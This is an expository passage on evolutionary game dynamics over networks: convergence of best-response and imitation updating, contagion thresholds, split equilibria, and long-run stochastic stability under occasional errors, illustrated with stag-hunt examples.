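The theorem gives no useful estimate of how long play takes to settle. The order has 8 turns for three players, 295 for ten and 328,450 for a hundred. If ten players are equally likely to move at each turn, a given stretch of 295 turns matches the order with probability 10⁻²⁹⁵. A population usually settles far sooner by some other route. With two actions, play can settle from any state in at most 2n switches. B-players who want A switch first, until none is left, and then A-players who want B switch until none is left. The second stage only adds B-players, so it cannot make anyone on B want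 A.

Among the five players who never settled, only players 1 and 2 want to switch at the start. If turns are random and each player is equally likely to be picked, player 1 moves before player 2 half the time, which puts all five on A and ends play. In the fixed rotation, player 2 always moves first.

The rotation is persistent, but it never contains the sequence that the theorem relies on. That sequence begins 1, 2, 1, and in the rotation player 1 never gets a second turn until all the others have had one. Sakhaei and colleagues illustrate this gap with the one-way ring. The five-player example shows that it also exists on two-way links, with only best-responders and imitators.

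### Lines, rings and trees

On some networks, play settles under every persistent order of updates. Hasheminejad and Ramazi prove this for mixed populations on a line by counting runs, which they call sections. A run is an unbroken stretch of players playing the same action, so the line A, A, B, A has three runs.

The number of runs never increases. A player whose neighbours all share its action never switches. A player between two neighbours on the other action may switch, which merges three runs into one. A player at the end of the line switches only to match its single neighbour, which removes a run. In the remaining case, a player has one neighbour on each action, and its switch moves the border between two runs by one place without changing the number of runs.

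The number of runs must eventually stop falling, and from then on borders can only move. The remaining step is to show that they do not move back and forth forever. A best-responder with one neighbour on each action always chooses the same action, whichever side the A-neighbour is on. Once the number of runs is constant, it can switch to that action at most once, because it would leave only if both neighbours were on the other action, and that switch would reduce the number of runs. Best-responders therefore eventually stop switching. After that only imitators can switch, and if they count their own incomes, they stop too, by the sorted-list argument.

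Every player on a ring also has two neighbours, so the same reasoning works there. Hasheminejad and Ramazi extend the result to sparse trees and to star-like trees, in which several lines meet at one player. A player with many neighbours is harder to analyse because its switch can create runs. A best-responder with a high threshold may switch away from A even when most of its neighbours play A, which creates a new border with each neighbour that stays on A.

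The ring result depends on the links having equal weight. Suppose three players form a ring, with weight 1 on the link between players 1 and 2, weight 2 between 1 and 3, and weight 3 between 2 and 3. Players 1 and 3 best-respond, and player 2 imitates player 1, who always has the highest payoff. Player 1 follows player 3, player 3 follows player 2, and player 2 follows player 1. If players 1, 2 and 3 start with B, A and A and take turns in the order 2, 1, 3, they keep switching forever.

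Hasheminejad and Ramazi left dense trees and general networks open. Hasheminejad's *Convergence Analysis of Heterogeneous Decision-making Populations Under the Coordinating Best-response and Imitation* also calls convergence on other networks an open challenge. The five players who never settle show that, on general networks, a persistent order can keep play from reaching an equilibrium. Their network contains triangles and so is not a tree, which means the example does not settle the question for dense trees.

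### More than two actions

With three actions, even best response can fail to be monotone. In an example from Sakhaei and colleagues, a player earns 30 from each match on A, 10 from each match on B and 1 from each match on C. Of the player's six neighbours, one is on A, four are on B and one is on C. B is the best response because it yields 40, while A yields 30 and C yields 1. If the four B-players move to C and the C-player moves to B, A still yields 30, but B now yields 10 and C yields 4. The best response becomes A, although no neighbour has moved to A.

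This can happen even with equal payoffs. Suppose every match pays 1, and a player has four neighbours on A and three on B. If two of the A-players switch to C, B becomes the best response even though no neighbour has switched to B. This cannot happen with two actions, because every player who leaves one action joins the other.

The induction fails at the same point. After player j + 1 switches to C, some earlier player may want to move from A to B, so the passes no longer add players to a single action. Play may still settle for other reasons. If all the players share the table in the first example and every link runs both ways, the total payoff from matches, counted once per link, rises each time a best-responder switches, so one-at-a-time best response must stop. For imitators, the previous section's sorted list of incomes similarly shows that play stops. But neither argument covers a network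 with both best-responders and imitators.

### Anticoordinators in well-mixed populations

An anticoordinator's rule is not monotone, because an anticoordinator can switch from A to B when more players choose A. The random-turn theorem therefore does not apply when the population includes anticoordinators. Most results on such mixtures are about well-mixed populations.

Coordinators and anticoordinators can fluctuate forever even without network structure. Ramazi and Roohi (2022), in *Characterizing Oscillations in Heterogeneous Populations of Coordinators and Anticoordinators*, emphasise that these oscillations can be complex even though nobody makes mistakes.

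*From Discrete to Continuous Binary Best-Response Dynamics* (Aghaeeyan and Ramazi, 2023) gives an example that shows where the fluctuations come from. Of 30 players, 12 are anticoordinators with a threshold of 0.885, and 3 are coordinators with a threshold of 0.89. The other 15 are coordinators with lower thresholds, who all eventually play A and keep playing it. The two high thresholds equal 26.55 and 26.7 players, so an anticoordinator wants A if at most 26 others play it, and each of the 3 high-threshold coordinators wants A if at least 27 others do.

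Suppose all the anticoordinators are on A and the three coordinators are on B, so 27 players are on A. The three coordinators each see 27 others on A and join them, which makes 30. Anticoordinators then leave until 27 players are on A again. But the three coordinators are now among the 27, so each sees only 26 others and goes back to B. That leaves 24 players on A, and anticoordinators return until there are 27. Other orders of turns produce other paths, but none ends, because no state satisfies everyone.

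With 240 players in the same proportions, the two thresholds become 212.4 and 213.6. The number 213 lies between them, and play can stop with 213 players on A. Aghaeeyan and Ramazi simulated this population 100 times at each of several sizes, from 30 to 3,840 players. The highest and lowest shares of A-players drew closer as the population grew, and eventually merged.

They prove that this happens in general. If the groups keep their proportions and each turn goes to a player chosen uniformly at random, the fluctuations in the share of players choosing A shrink to zero with probability one as the population grows. They exclude cases where a threshold exactly equals the combined share of certain groups.

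In a very large population the random turns average out. Let x be the share of players on A, and W(x) the share who would want A in response. Then

dx/dt = W(x) − x,

if one unit of time is as many turns as there are players. The function W jumps at each threshold, and exactly at a jump the rate of change can take any value in a range, which makes the equation a *differential inclusion*. Between jumps, the direction of movement depends only on x. The share therefore cannot go round in a cycle, because it would have to pass through the same value once on the way up and once on the way down.

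Another of their examples has 60% anticoordinators with a threshold of 0.85, 30% coordinators with a threshold of 0.75 and 10% coordinators with a threshold of 0.35. For x between 0.35 and 0.75, the anticoordinators and the coordinators with the lower threshold want A, so W is 0.7 and x moves towards 0.7. Between 0.75 and 0.85 everyone wants A, so x rises. Above 0.85 only the coordinators want A, so x falls. The population therefore ends near 0.7 if it starts below 0.75, and near 0.85 if it starts above. There is also an unstable equilibrium at 0.75.

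The theorem allows perpetual switching in a large finite population, but the total will fluctuate only slightly. One-at-a-time updating also matters, because if everyone revised at once, a population of anticoordinators with a threshold of one half could swing between all A and all B, however large it was.

Imitators make the analysis harder because x alone no longer determines what they do. They respond to the highest income anyone actually earns, which depends on which groups have members playing each action. Le, Rajaee and Ramazi (2022), in *Heterogeneous Mixed Populations of Coordinating, Anticoordinating, and Imitating Individuals*, found that a finite population of all three types may have no equilibrium, one or several, and may fluctuate forever even if an equilibrium exists. By contrast, they cite an earlier result that a population of imitators and best-responders who all have anticoordination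 payoffs settles whenever it has an equilibrium.

One of the populations Le and colleagues study has 20 imitators, 29 anticoordinators and 26 coordinators. It has four equilibria, with 24, 30, 36 and 46 players choosing A. In three of them, all the imitators play the same action. In the one with 30 A-players, 15 imitators play A and 5 play B, and they don't switch only because the best-paid A-player and the best-paid B-player both earn exactly 45. If one more imitator switches to A, the top income among A-players rises to 48.7 while the top income among B-players stays at 45, so all the imitators want to play A. If one switches to B instead, the top income among A-players falls to 41.3 and all the imitators want to play B. Le and colleagues show more generally that only equilibria in which all the imitators play the same action are likely to be stable.

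Aghaeeyan and Ramazi (2026), in *From Discrete to Continuous Mixed Populations of Conformists, Nonconformists, and Imitators*, prove that these fluctuations also shrink in large populations when all three types are present. In their example, people can enrol for a free flu shot, cancel and enrol again. Enrolment fluctuated in a population of 100, and fluctuated less with 200 and 400 people. They suggest that large swings in real enrolment data would probably come from outside causes, such as changes in policy or supply. That inference relies on the model's assumption that everyone responds to the same population-wide figures.

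A companion paper, *From Discrete to Continuous Highest-earning Imitation Dynamics* (Aghaeeyan and Ramazi, 2026), proves the same for populations made up only of imitators. It covers Fu and Ramazi's population of 100 imitators, where wide swings began when all five members of one small group happened to be playing A at once. In a population of 10,000 with the same proportions, that group would have 500 members, who would be far less likely to all play A at once.

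On networks, size can have the opposite effect. Cao and colleagues prove that as a sparse random network of coordinators, anticoordinators and stubborn players grows, equilibria almost surely disappear. One possible reason is that a large sparse random network usually contains many pairs of players linked only to each other. If one player in a pair is a coordinator and the other an anticoordinator, they play matching pennies forever. A single such pair rules out an equilibrium, though it hardly changes the overall share of players choosing A.

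Larger swings may also persist on networks. Cao and colleagues approximate one-at-a-time best response by differential equations that account for who is linked to whom. The solutions tend to settle when few links join coordinators to anticoordinators, but can oscillate periodically when many do. The argument that rules out cycles in a well-mixed population fails here because coordinators and anticoordinators may see different shares of A-players among their neighbours, and a single number no longer describes the state. Aghaeeyan and Ramazi leave open whether their result extends to any structured populations, such as networks where everyone has the same number of neighbours.

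## When the network agrees and when it stays split

When players with coordination payoffs take turns best-responding on two-way links, play always settles, but both actions may still be in use. Whether such a split can last depends on how many of each player's links stay within their own group and what share of neighbours must choose an action for the player to prefer it.

### A test for a split

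Suppose all players have the same threshold share q and keep their current action in a tie. A state with both actions in use is then an equilibrium exactly when

- every A-player has at least a share q of their neighbours on A, and
- every B-player has at least a share 1 − q of their neighbours on B.

Suppose a network has two groups of five players, one playing A and the other playing B. All players in a group are neighbours, and a single link joins the two groups. Eight of the ten players have neighbours only in their own group, so they keep their action for any q. The two players on the link each have four of five neighbours playing the same action as they do. The A-player stays with A if q is at most 4/5, and the B-player stays with B if 1 − q is at most 4/5, which means that q is at least 1/5. The split is therefore an equilibrium for every q from 1/5 to 4/5.

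Outside this range, one action takes over. If q is 0.15, the B-player on the link switches to A because one of its five neighbours plays A. Each of the other four B-players then has one A-player among its four neighbours, a share of 1/4, so they switch too. If q is above 4/5, B spreads through the A group in the same way.

In the stag hunt q is 2/3, so one group can keep hunting stag while the other hunts hare. Four of the hare hunters earn 8 each, and the one on the link earns 11. Each of them would earn at least 16 if everyone hunted stag, but a hare hunter who switched alone would earn nothing, or 4 if on the link.

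A split is harder to sustain when players have more neighbours in the other group. If each player has k such neighbours, the split is an equilibrium for q between k/(4 + k) and 4/(4 + k). With k = 1 there are five links between the groups instead of one, but the range is still 1/5 to 4/5 because nobody has more than one neighbour in the other group. With k = 4 the split is an equilibrium only at q = 1/2, and with k = 5, when all ten players are neighbours of one another, it is not an equilibrium for any q.

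Extra links can also move the border between the actions without removing it. Suppose q is 1/2 and one A-player has links to all five B-players. This player has four neighbours on A and five on B, so it switches to B. The other four A-players still have three of their four neighbours on A, so they stay on A. The network settles with four players on A and six on B.

If players have different thresholds, the test compares each player with their own, which is why even the four-player path could hold a split.

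### How far an action can spread

In *Contagion*, Morris (2000) asks when an action can spread from a finite group to everyone in an infinite population where each player has finitely many neighbours. The answer depends on cohesive groups. A group is *p-cohesive* if every member has at least a share p of their neighbours inside it. In a split equilibrium, the A-players form a q-cohesive group and the B-players a (1 − q)-cohesive one.

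Cohesive groups also stop an action from spreading. Suppose some players start on A and never leave it, while everyone else starts on B. If the players starting on B include a (1 − q)-cohesive group, no member can be the first in the group to switch, because at least a share 1 − q of each member's neighbors still play B. Conversely, if A stops spreading before it reaches everyone, at least a share 1 − q of each remaining B-player's neighbors play B, so the remaining B-players form a (1 − q)-cohesive group. The textbook chapter *Cascading Behavior in Networks* (Easley and Kleinberg, 2010) calls such groups clusters.

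The *contagion threshold* of a network is the value of q below which A can spread from some finite group to the whole population. On an infinite line it is 1/2, because a player next to a block of A-players has one of two neighbours playing A. On a square grid where everyone has four neighbours, it is 1/4. Any finite starting group fits inside a rectangle, and each player outside the rectangle has at most one neighbour inside it. The players outside therefore form a 3/4-cohesive group, and A cannot spread beyond the rectangle unless q is below 1/4. If diagonal neighbours count too, a player beside a long straight edge of a block of A-players has three of eight neighbours playing A, and the threshold rises to 3/8.

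No network has a contagion threshold above 1/2. Suppose the starting group always plays A, which is the best case for A. Players who join later then never leave, because the number of their neighbours playing A can only grow. If q is 1/2 or more, each player who joins A has more neighbours on A than on B, so joining reduces the number of links between A-players and B-players by at least one. The initial number of these links is finite, because the starting group is finite and each player has finitely many links. The number of converts can't exceed that initial number, so the rest of the population stays on B.

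The same limit holds in a finite network. If q is at least 1/2 and the starting group has 20 links to outsiders, the group can convert at most 20 outsiders.

A threshold share below 1/2 means that A is risk-dominant, so only a risk-dominant action can spread from a finite group to an infinite population. Stag hunting cannot, even though it pays everyone more. (Which action prevails when players make occasional errors is a separate question.)

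Morris found that contagion is easiest when interaction is uniform enough across the population and the number of players within k steps of a given player does not grow exponentially in k. An infinite tree in which everyone has three neighbours fails the second condition, since each step outwards reaches twice as many new players as the one before. Its contagion threshold is 1/3, because a player just outside a connected group of A-players has only one of its three neighbours in the group. If everyone had ten neighbours, the threshold would be 1/10.

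### Agreement under any outside signal

Thresholds may also change while people are deciding, for instance because of a campaign. In *Robust Coordination of Linear Threshold Dynamics on Directed Weighted Networks*, Arditti, Como, Fagnani and Vanelli study when best-responders reach consensus no matter how an outside signal changes their thresholds. In their model, links can have any positive weight and can be one-way.

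Let Wᵢⱼ be the weight that player i gives to player j, and wᵢ the total weight that i gives to others. Write xⱼ = 1 if j plays A and xⱼ = −1 if j plays B. When i revises at time t, i chooses A if

Σ Wᵢⱼxⱼ + hᵢ(t) > 0,

chooses B if the sum is negative, and keeps the current action if it is zero. Here hᵢ(t) is the signal to player i. It gives the player a threshold share of

qᵢ(t) = 1/2 − hᵢ(t)/(2wᵢ).

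If every link has weight 1, a signal of 1 has the same effect as one extra neighbour who always plays A. A signal above wᵢ makes the player stubborn for A, and one below −wᵢ makes them stubborn for B. The signal hᵢ can vary over time in any way between known limits hᵢ⁻ and hᵢ⁺. Players revise one at a time, at random moments.

The central condition is *indecomposability*. Divide the players into an A-group and a B-group, neither of them empty. The network is indecomposable if every such division contains at least one player who would switch even if the signal did all it could to keep that player in place. For an A-player this means

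weight on A-players + hᵢ⁺ < weight on B-players,

and for a B-player

weight on B-players − hᵢ⁻ < weight on A-players.

If the network is not indecomposable, some division contains no such player. A constant signal that gives hᵢ⁺ to everyone in the A-group and hᵢ⁻ to everyone in the B-group can then preserve the split. If the network is indecomposable, play reaches consensus with probability one from every starting state and under every signal within the limits.

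What happens after that depends on whom the signal can make stubborn.

| Range of the signal | Outcome in an indecomposable network |
|---|---|
| Nobody can become stubborn | Play stays in the first consensus it reaches |
| Somebody is always stubborn for A, and nobody can become stubborn for B | Everyone ends on A and stays there |
| Somebody can become stubborn for A, and somebody (perhaps the same player) for B | Some signals make play visit both consensus states infinitely often |

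The second row also holds with A and B swapped. If the signal can make someone stubborn for A, but only some of the time, and can never make anyone stubborn for B, then once play reaches all A, it stays there, but it may leave all B.

One-way links rule out the usual potential function, so the proof relies on monotonicity. It starts from any state and fixes the signal so that it holds each player to their current action as strongly as the limits allow. As with any monotone rule, play can then reach an equilibrium in two stages, first with switches only from B to A and then only from A to B. Because the network is indecomposable, this equilibrium must be a consensus.

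If the consensus is all A, the first stage must already have reached it. If it is all B, switches from A to B alone would have led there from the starting state, because B becomes more attractive as fewer players choose A. In both cases, at most n switches in a single direction lead to consensus. Each of these players switches even under the signal least favorable to switching, so they would also switch under any other signal. When players take turns at random, play will eventually follow such a path. The proof gives no useful estimate of how long this takes, since it shows only that the chance of following the path is at least 1/nⁿ.

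Two signals can together preserve a split even if neither would do so alone. In an example from Arditti and colleagues, player 1 observes player 2, player 2 observes players 3, 4 and 5, player 3 observes 1 and 5, player 4 observes 2 and 5, and player 5 observes 2, 3 and 4. All weights are 1. The two consensus states are the only equilibria when there is no signal, when only player 2 gets a signal of −1, and when only player 5 gets a signal of 1. When both players get these signals, there is also a split equilibrium.

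With both signals present, the state (B, B, B, A, A) is an equilibrium, a problem that testing the signals one at a time would not reveal. Player 2 sees two A-players and one B-player, and player 5 sees two B-players and one A-player, but the signals turn both counts into ties. Players 3 and 4 each see one A-player and one B-player, and player 1 already matches player 2.

In another example, a signal to player 1 can move all seven players in a network. Player 2 observes only player 1, and each later player observes three others, at least two of whom have lower numbers. So if player 1 sticks to an action, player 2 follows, then player 3, and so on to player 7. Player 1 observes three others, so a signal between −3 and 3 cannot make player 1 stick to an action whatever the others do, and play settles on one of the two actions. If the signal always exceeds 3, everyone ends on A. If the signal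 can range from −3.1 to 3.1, it can move all seven players back and forth forever.

### Large random networks

There are 2ⁿ − 2 ways to divide n players, so checking every division quickly becomes impractical. Como, Rossi and Fagnani (2018), in *Threshold models of cascades in large-scale networks*, note that even when all players have the same threshold share, finding a group that passes the test for a split is computationally hard on a general network. They instead use only the numbers of links and the thresholds to predict how many players will adopt an action.

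Suppose each player observes k others, chosen at random, and plays A at the next step if at least r of them do now. Everyone revises at once. If a share x of players is on A, the share at the next step is approximately

φ(x) = probability of at least r successes in k independent trials, each with chance x.

The trials are nearly independent because a large random network has few short loops, so the people one player observes rarely influence one another. Como and colleagues prove that the approximation is accurate on all but a small fraction of such networks, and that this fraction shrinks to zero as the networks grow.

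If 2 ≤ r < k, there is a critical share of players starting on A. With k = 7 and r = 3, it is about 25.6%. In simulations with 2,000 players, A died out when 24.6% started on it and took over when 26.6% did. At 25.6%, A took over in about half of the runs and died out in the others.

Networks with mixed thresholds can settle with only some players on A. In one of their examples, 45% of players observe 14 others and need at least 3 of them on A to adopt it, while 55% observe 11 and need at least 9. Any starting share between roughly 14% and 81% leads to about 45% on A, because nearly all the low-threshold players adopt it and hardly any of the others do.

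A can also spread from a very small share of players if enough others will choose it after seeing one player do so. When everyone observes seven others and a player's threshold is unrelated to how many people observe them, this happens if more than one player in seven has a threshold of 1.

The approximation for players who can return to B applies only to one-way networks. With two-way links, a neighbour's current action may depend on the player's own earlier action, so the trials are no longer independent. For two-way networks, Como and colleagues prove the result only for a version in which players who adopt A can never leave it.

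### Which networks have many equilibria

Xia and colleagues counted the equilibria of networks with 30 players and an average of four neighbours each, using threshold shares of 0.26, 0.37 and 0.49. They varied the clustering coefficient, which measures how often two neighbours of the same player are neighbours of each other. Networks with more clustering had fewer equilibria, and coordinators needed more switches to reach one.

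Clustering is different from cohesion, so this is consistent with the role of cohesive groups. On a ring where everyone has links to the two nearest players on each side, half of the pairs of a player's neighbours are linked to each other, yet the two consensus states are the only equilibria at all three thresholds. A B-player at the edge of a block of A-players has two of four neighbours on A, which is enough to make that player switch, so the block keeps growing. The two groups of five have a clustering coefficient of 0.88 and can hold a split because only one link joins them, whereas neighbourhoods on the ring overlap all the way round.

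Networks whose links are concentrated on a few hubs also had fewer equilibria, because most other players follow the hubs. Coordinators reached equilibrium in fewer switches on these networks. Xia and colleagues found that, across all the networks, the number of equilibria rose and then fell as average path length increased, much as it does on their chains of hubs.

When each player started on A or B with equal probability, the most likely outcome in the networks studied was consensus on the action that needed the smaller share of neighbours. Although a network can have many equilibria, play rarely reached most of the split ones.

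The outcomes were tested for robustness by adding one random link to networks that had settled. The extra link makes no difference to a consensus, but it can turn a split into a consensus by giving a player one more neighbour who plays the other action.

Network measures predict the number of equilibria only roughly. Complete bipartite networks, where each player on one side has links to everyone on the other, have no clustering but typically only two equilibria. The number can also jump when q times the most common number of neighbours is a whole number, because players can then be tied between the two actions and content with either.

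### Splits as loops on planar networks

If a network can be drawn on a flat sheet without crossing links, the stability of a split can be checked geometrically. *Structured Coordination Games on Planar Graphs* (McAlister, 2026) uses payoffs of 1 for a match and 0 for a mismatch, so q is 1/2. A player then switches only if this reduces the number of mismatched links, so a split is an equilibrium if no single switch would reduce that number.

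The geometry comes from the *dual* network, which has a point in each region of the drawing, including the region outside it, and an edge across each link joining the points on either side. Each player sits inside a face of the dual, and that face has one edge for each of the player's links. The edges that cross mismatched links form closed loops, which separate the A-players from the B-players.

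When a player switches, the edges of that player's face that were in a loop leave it, and the face's other edges join. A best-responder switches when more than half of the face's edges are in a loop, so the switch shortens the loops' total length. McAlister compares the loop to a rubber band stretched around a polyhedron. If the band can always slide off, consensus is the only kind of equilibrium.

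Suppose eight players sit at the corners of a cube, with its edges as links, and the top four play A while the bottom four play B. In the dual octahedron, each player is a triangular face, and the edges separating A from B form a loop of four around the equator. Each face has one edge on the loop and two off it, so switching any player would make the loop longer, and the split is an equilibrium. If four players sit at the corners of a tetrahedron, two on A and two on B, the loop also has four edges, but each face has two of them. Any single switch shortens the loop to three edges. The last player on the minority action then switches too, and the loop disappears because all four play the same action.

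McAlister proves that simultaneous best response is equivalent to a *cycle shortening flow*, which changes all such faces at once. This flow need not shorten the loops at every step. In McAlister's worked example, it ends up alternating between two states. A simpler example is the tetrahedron, where all four players swap actions at every step if they revise together. Each edge belongs to two faces, so the two changes cancel and the loop stays where it was, although every player wants to switch. A loop that the flow leaves in place is therefore not always an equilibrium.

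With more than two actions, the borders between groups can meet at junctions. A set of borders that no local change can shorten still gives an equilibrium, but some equilibria do not arise this way. The method also does not make equilibria faster to compute, since searching for locally shortest loops takes as much work as searching for the equilibria directly.

### When opinions change along with actions

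People may also discuss which action they prefer, and this may change their opinions. *Coevolution of Actions and Opinions in Networks of Coordinating and Anti-Coordinating Agents* (Liang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) models this by giving each player an action and an opinion between −1 (firmly for B) and 1 (firmly for A). Players gain from matching their neighbours' actions, holding opinions close to their neighbours' and acting consistently with their own opinion, with weights λ(1 − β), (1 − λ)β and λβ respectively.

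A player who revises chooses an action and an opinion together. If both actions are equally good and the same network carries actions and opinions, the player chooses A when

(1 − β)m + 2β(1 − λ)ȳ > 0,

where m is the neighbours' average action, counting A as 1 and B as −1, and ȳ is their average opinion. The new opinion is (1 − λ)ȳ plus λ times the new action. Neighbours' opinions thus shift a player's threshold much as an outside signal does, except that they also respond to play.

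Liang and colleagues assume that λ and β lie strictly between 0 and 1 and are the same for everyone, that links have the same weight in both directions, and that each player's weights add up to 1. They also assume that everyone revises at least once in every T steps. Linked players must not always revise at the same time, because two players with opposite actions and opinions would then swap both forever, as they do under ordinary best response.

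Full agreement, where everyone takes the same action and holds the corresponding extreme opinion, is always an equilibrium among coordinators. Liang and colleagues give two sets of starting states that lead to it.

The first result covers populations in which everyone already has an opinion in favour of A, though some still play B. Matching on A gives a payoff of 1 + α and matching on B gives 1, so q is 1/(2 + α). Everyone ends up playing A if the share of weight placed on A-players is at least q for each A-player and more than q for each B-player. Under these conditions, every B-player already wants to switch, so best response to actions alone would also lead everyone to A. The result therefore shows that opinions in favour of A do not prevent this outcome.

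The second applies when two groups start with opposing actions and matching opinions, both actions are equally good, and one network carries both. Let

c = max{(1 − 2λ)/(1 − λ), 1/2 + β(1 − λ)/(2(1 − λβ))}.

Everyone ends up playing A if each member of the A-group has more than a share c of their weight inside that group and each member of the B-group has less than 1 − c inside theirs. Liang and colleagues restate an earlier result that the split lasts if each member of both groups has more than c inside their own group.

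An A-player is most likely to leave when fellow A-players have opinions of 0 and B-players have opinions of −1. In that case, with a share s of weight inside the A-group, the player stays if (1 − β)(2s − 1) exceeds 2β(1 − λ)(1 − s). This condition gives the second term in c. The first term ensures that the player's new opinion still favours A.

With λ = 0.8 and β = 0.6, c is about 0.615. If each player in the two groups of five has one neighbour in the other group and all links have equal weight, every player has 0.8 of their weight inside their own group. This exceeds c, so the split lasts. With λ = 0.5 and β = 0.8, c rises to 5/6, which is above 0.8, and the guarantee no longer applies. The outcome then depends on how strong the players' initial opinions are. If every player's opinion fully matches their action, the split still lasts. If the A-players start with opinions of 0 and the B-players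 with opinions of −1, the first A-player to revise switches to B, and the other A-players follow.

Opinions can keep players in agreement even when they are anticoordinators, who prefer to act differently from their neighbours. If both actions are equally good, full agreement is an equilibrium among them when 2β(1 − λ) exceeds 1 − β. A player who switched actions would gain by differing from their neighbours, but would lose more by departing from the shared opinion or by acting against it.

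## Occasional errors and long-run selection

If players sometimes take the action their updating rule does not prescribe, a few such errors can move the network out of any equilibrium, even a consensus. Long-run analysis therefore looks at the share of time the network is in each state. When errors are rare, the network is often in one state nearly all the time, though not necessarily the one with the highest payoffs. A state is *stochastically stable* if its long-run share of time stays above zero as the error rate approaches zero.

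### The logit rule

Under the logit rule, also called log-linear response, one randomly chosen player revises at each turn and takes A with probability

e^(βu(A)) / (e^(βu(A)) + e^(βu(B))).

At β = 0 the player chooses each action with equal probability, and as β grows the rule approaches best response. Errors that would lose the player more payoff are less likely.

Suppose all players have the same payoff table and every link runs both ways. The game then has an exact potential, the function −KΦ from one-at-a-time best response. Up to a constant, it equals

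V = (R − T) × (number of A–A links) + (P − S) × (number of B–B links).

Each switch changes V by exactly what the switching player gains.

The long-run distribution follows from comparing two states, x and y, that differ only in the action of player i, who plays B in x and A in y. With n players, the chance that one turn takes play from x to y is

(1/n) × e^(βu(A)) / (e^(βu(A)) + e^(βu(B))).

The chance of going from y to x has e^(βu(B)) on top and is otherwise identical, because i's neighbours are doing the same things in both states. The first chance divided by the second is therefore e^(β[u(A) − u(B)]), or e^(β[V(y) − V(x)]). If each state has a probability proportional to e^(βV), play moves from x to y exactly as often as from y to x. This holds for every such pair, so the distribution

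μ(x) = e^(βV(x)) / Σ e^(βV(z)),

where the sum runs over all states z, does not change from one turn to the next. Play can get from any state to any other, so no other distribution has this property, and play approaches this one from every start.

As β grows, long-run play concentrates on the state with the highest V. Each link adds at most the larger of R − T and P − S to V, and on a connected network every link adds this much only when all players take the risk-dominant action. Wang, Akyol and Vasconcelos (2026), in *Learning to Coordinate over Networks with Bounded Rationality*, prove the result for every connected network with two-way links. If R − T and P − S are equal, both consensus states have the highest V.

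The derivation needs an exact potential, so it fails for the stag hunter and partner whose gains and losses around a loop of moves did not add up to zero. If players have different thresholds but the same K, the formula still holds, but V may be highest when players are split between the two actions.

### Ten stag hunters on a ring

In the stag hunt with R = 4, S = 0, T = 3 and P = 2, a link between two stag hunters adds 1 to V and a link between two hare hunters adds 2. On a ring of ten players, V is 10 when everyone hunts stag and 20 when everyone hunts hare. Play is therefore in the all-hare state e^(10β) times as long as in the all-stag state, although everyone's payoff is twice as high in the all-stag state.

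| β | Error rate when both neighbours hunt hare | Error rate when both hunt stag | Time at all hare | Time at all stag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 27% | 14% | 0.09% |
| 1 | 1.8% | 12% | 76% | 0.003% |
| 2 | 0.03% | 1.8% | 99.6% | 0.0000002% |

The paths between the two states explain the difference. From all stag, the first player to switch to hare lowers V by 2. Each neighbour then has one stag hunter and one hare hunter beside them and gains 1 by switching to hare, so V rises with each further switch along the ring. From all hare, the first player to switch to stag lowers V by 4, and each player who then extends the run of stag hunters lowers it by another 1. When only one hare hunter is left, V is 12 below its starting value, and that player gains by switching to stag.

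With β fixed, extra links make agreement more reliable. When β is 0.5 and all ten players are neighbours, play spends 99.9% of its time at all hare, compared with 14% on the ring. The difference arises because an error loses payoff against nine neighbours instead of two. Wang and colleagues prove that the long-run chance of perfect coordination rises with the number of neighbours when everyone has equally many, and with the number of links on irregular networks. They also find that, in large populations, spreading a given number of links evenly makes coordination most likely.

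### Counting errors

Kandori, Mailath and Rob (1993), in *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games*, and Young (1993), in *The Evolution of Conventions*, assumed a simpler kind of error, whose probability ε does not depend on how much payoff the player loses by making it. *Stochastic stability in spatial games* calls best response with such errors "perturbed best response". The long-run distribution usually has no simple formula, but when ε is small, a transition that needs k errors has a probability of order εᵏ, so counting the errors each transition needs is enough to find where play spends most of its time.

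Bergin and Lipman (1996), in *Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations*, illustrate the method with R = 8, S = 0, T = 4 and P = 6. Each player plays all the others and revises in every period. A is payoff-dominant, but its threshold share is 0.6, so B is risk-dominant.

With 12 players, five errors in one period are enough to move the population from all A to all B. The seven players still on A each see five of the other eleven on B and switch. The five who erred see only four others on B and go back to A, but a period later they see seven players on B and switch again, so everyone plays B. The reverse move takes eight errors in one period. At an error rate of 1%, five or more errors coincide about once in 13 million periods, and eight or more about once in 21 trillion. The population therefore spends more than 99.999% of its time on B.

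With more than two resting states, Young's method compares trees, as Le and colleagues describe. Each tree has one resting state as its root and one arrow from each of the others, so that following the arrows always leads to the root. Each arrow is labelled with the smallest number of errors that can produce that move, and the tree's total is the sum of these labels. The stochastically stable states are the roots of the trees with the lowest total.

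The two groups of five from the previous section, joined by a single link, have four resting states under the stag hunt payoffs and one-at-a-time updating, since each group can hunt stag or hare.

- If both groups hunt stag, two errors can turn one group to hare, because a player with two of four neighbours on hare prefers hare.
- The second group then needs only one error. The player on the link already has a hare hunter across it and joins as soon as there is another inside the group.
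- Turning a group from hare to stag takes three errors, whatever the other group does.

The minimum number of errors in a tree is 2 + 1 + 1 = 4 for all hare, 2 + 3 + 1 = 6 for either split and 3 + 3 + 1 = 7 for all stag. All hare is therefore stochastically stable, and splits that would last forever without errors are only temporary when errors occur.

### How long the change takes

The wait is thirteen million periods even with only 12 people, and with uniform play the number of errors needed grows in proportion to the population. A long-run prediction may therefore describe something people will never see. Ellison (1993), in *Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination*, raised this objection and gave the best-known reply, which is that the length of the wait depends on whom people meet.

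Suppose the same 12 people stand on a ring, play only their two neighbours and revise one at a time. When everyone plays A, someone errs about once in 100 turns. If either neighbour gets a turn before the player who erred, which happens two times in three, that neighbour also moves to B, and neither then has reason to switch back. B then spreads without further errors. The change from all A to all B takes roughly 200 turns, or fewer than 20 per player. Returning to all A takes at least six errors, because a B-player switches without an error only when both neighbours play A. Ellison concluded that history largely determines play in large populations with uniform matching, whereas evolutionary forces may determine it when players interact with small sets of neighbours.

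Montanari and Saberi (2008), in *Convergence to Equilibrium in Local Interaction Games and Ising Models*, show that small neighbourhoods do not guarantee fast convergence to the risk-dominant consensus. They study how long play under the logit rule takes to reach that consensus from the worst starting state. When β is large, the time grows like e^(βD), where D is a barrier that depends on the network. For a start at all stag, D is the largest drop in V below its starting value along the route to all hare that keeps this drop as small as possible. The barrier is 2 on a ring of any size. If everyone is linked to everyone, it is 18 for ten players and 70 for twenty.

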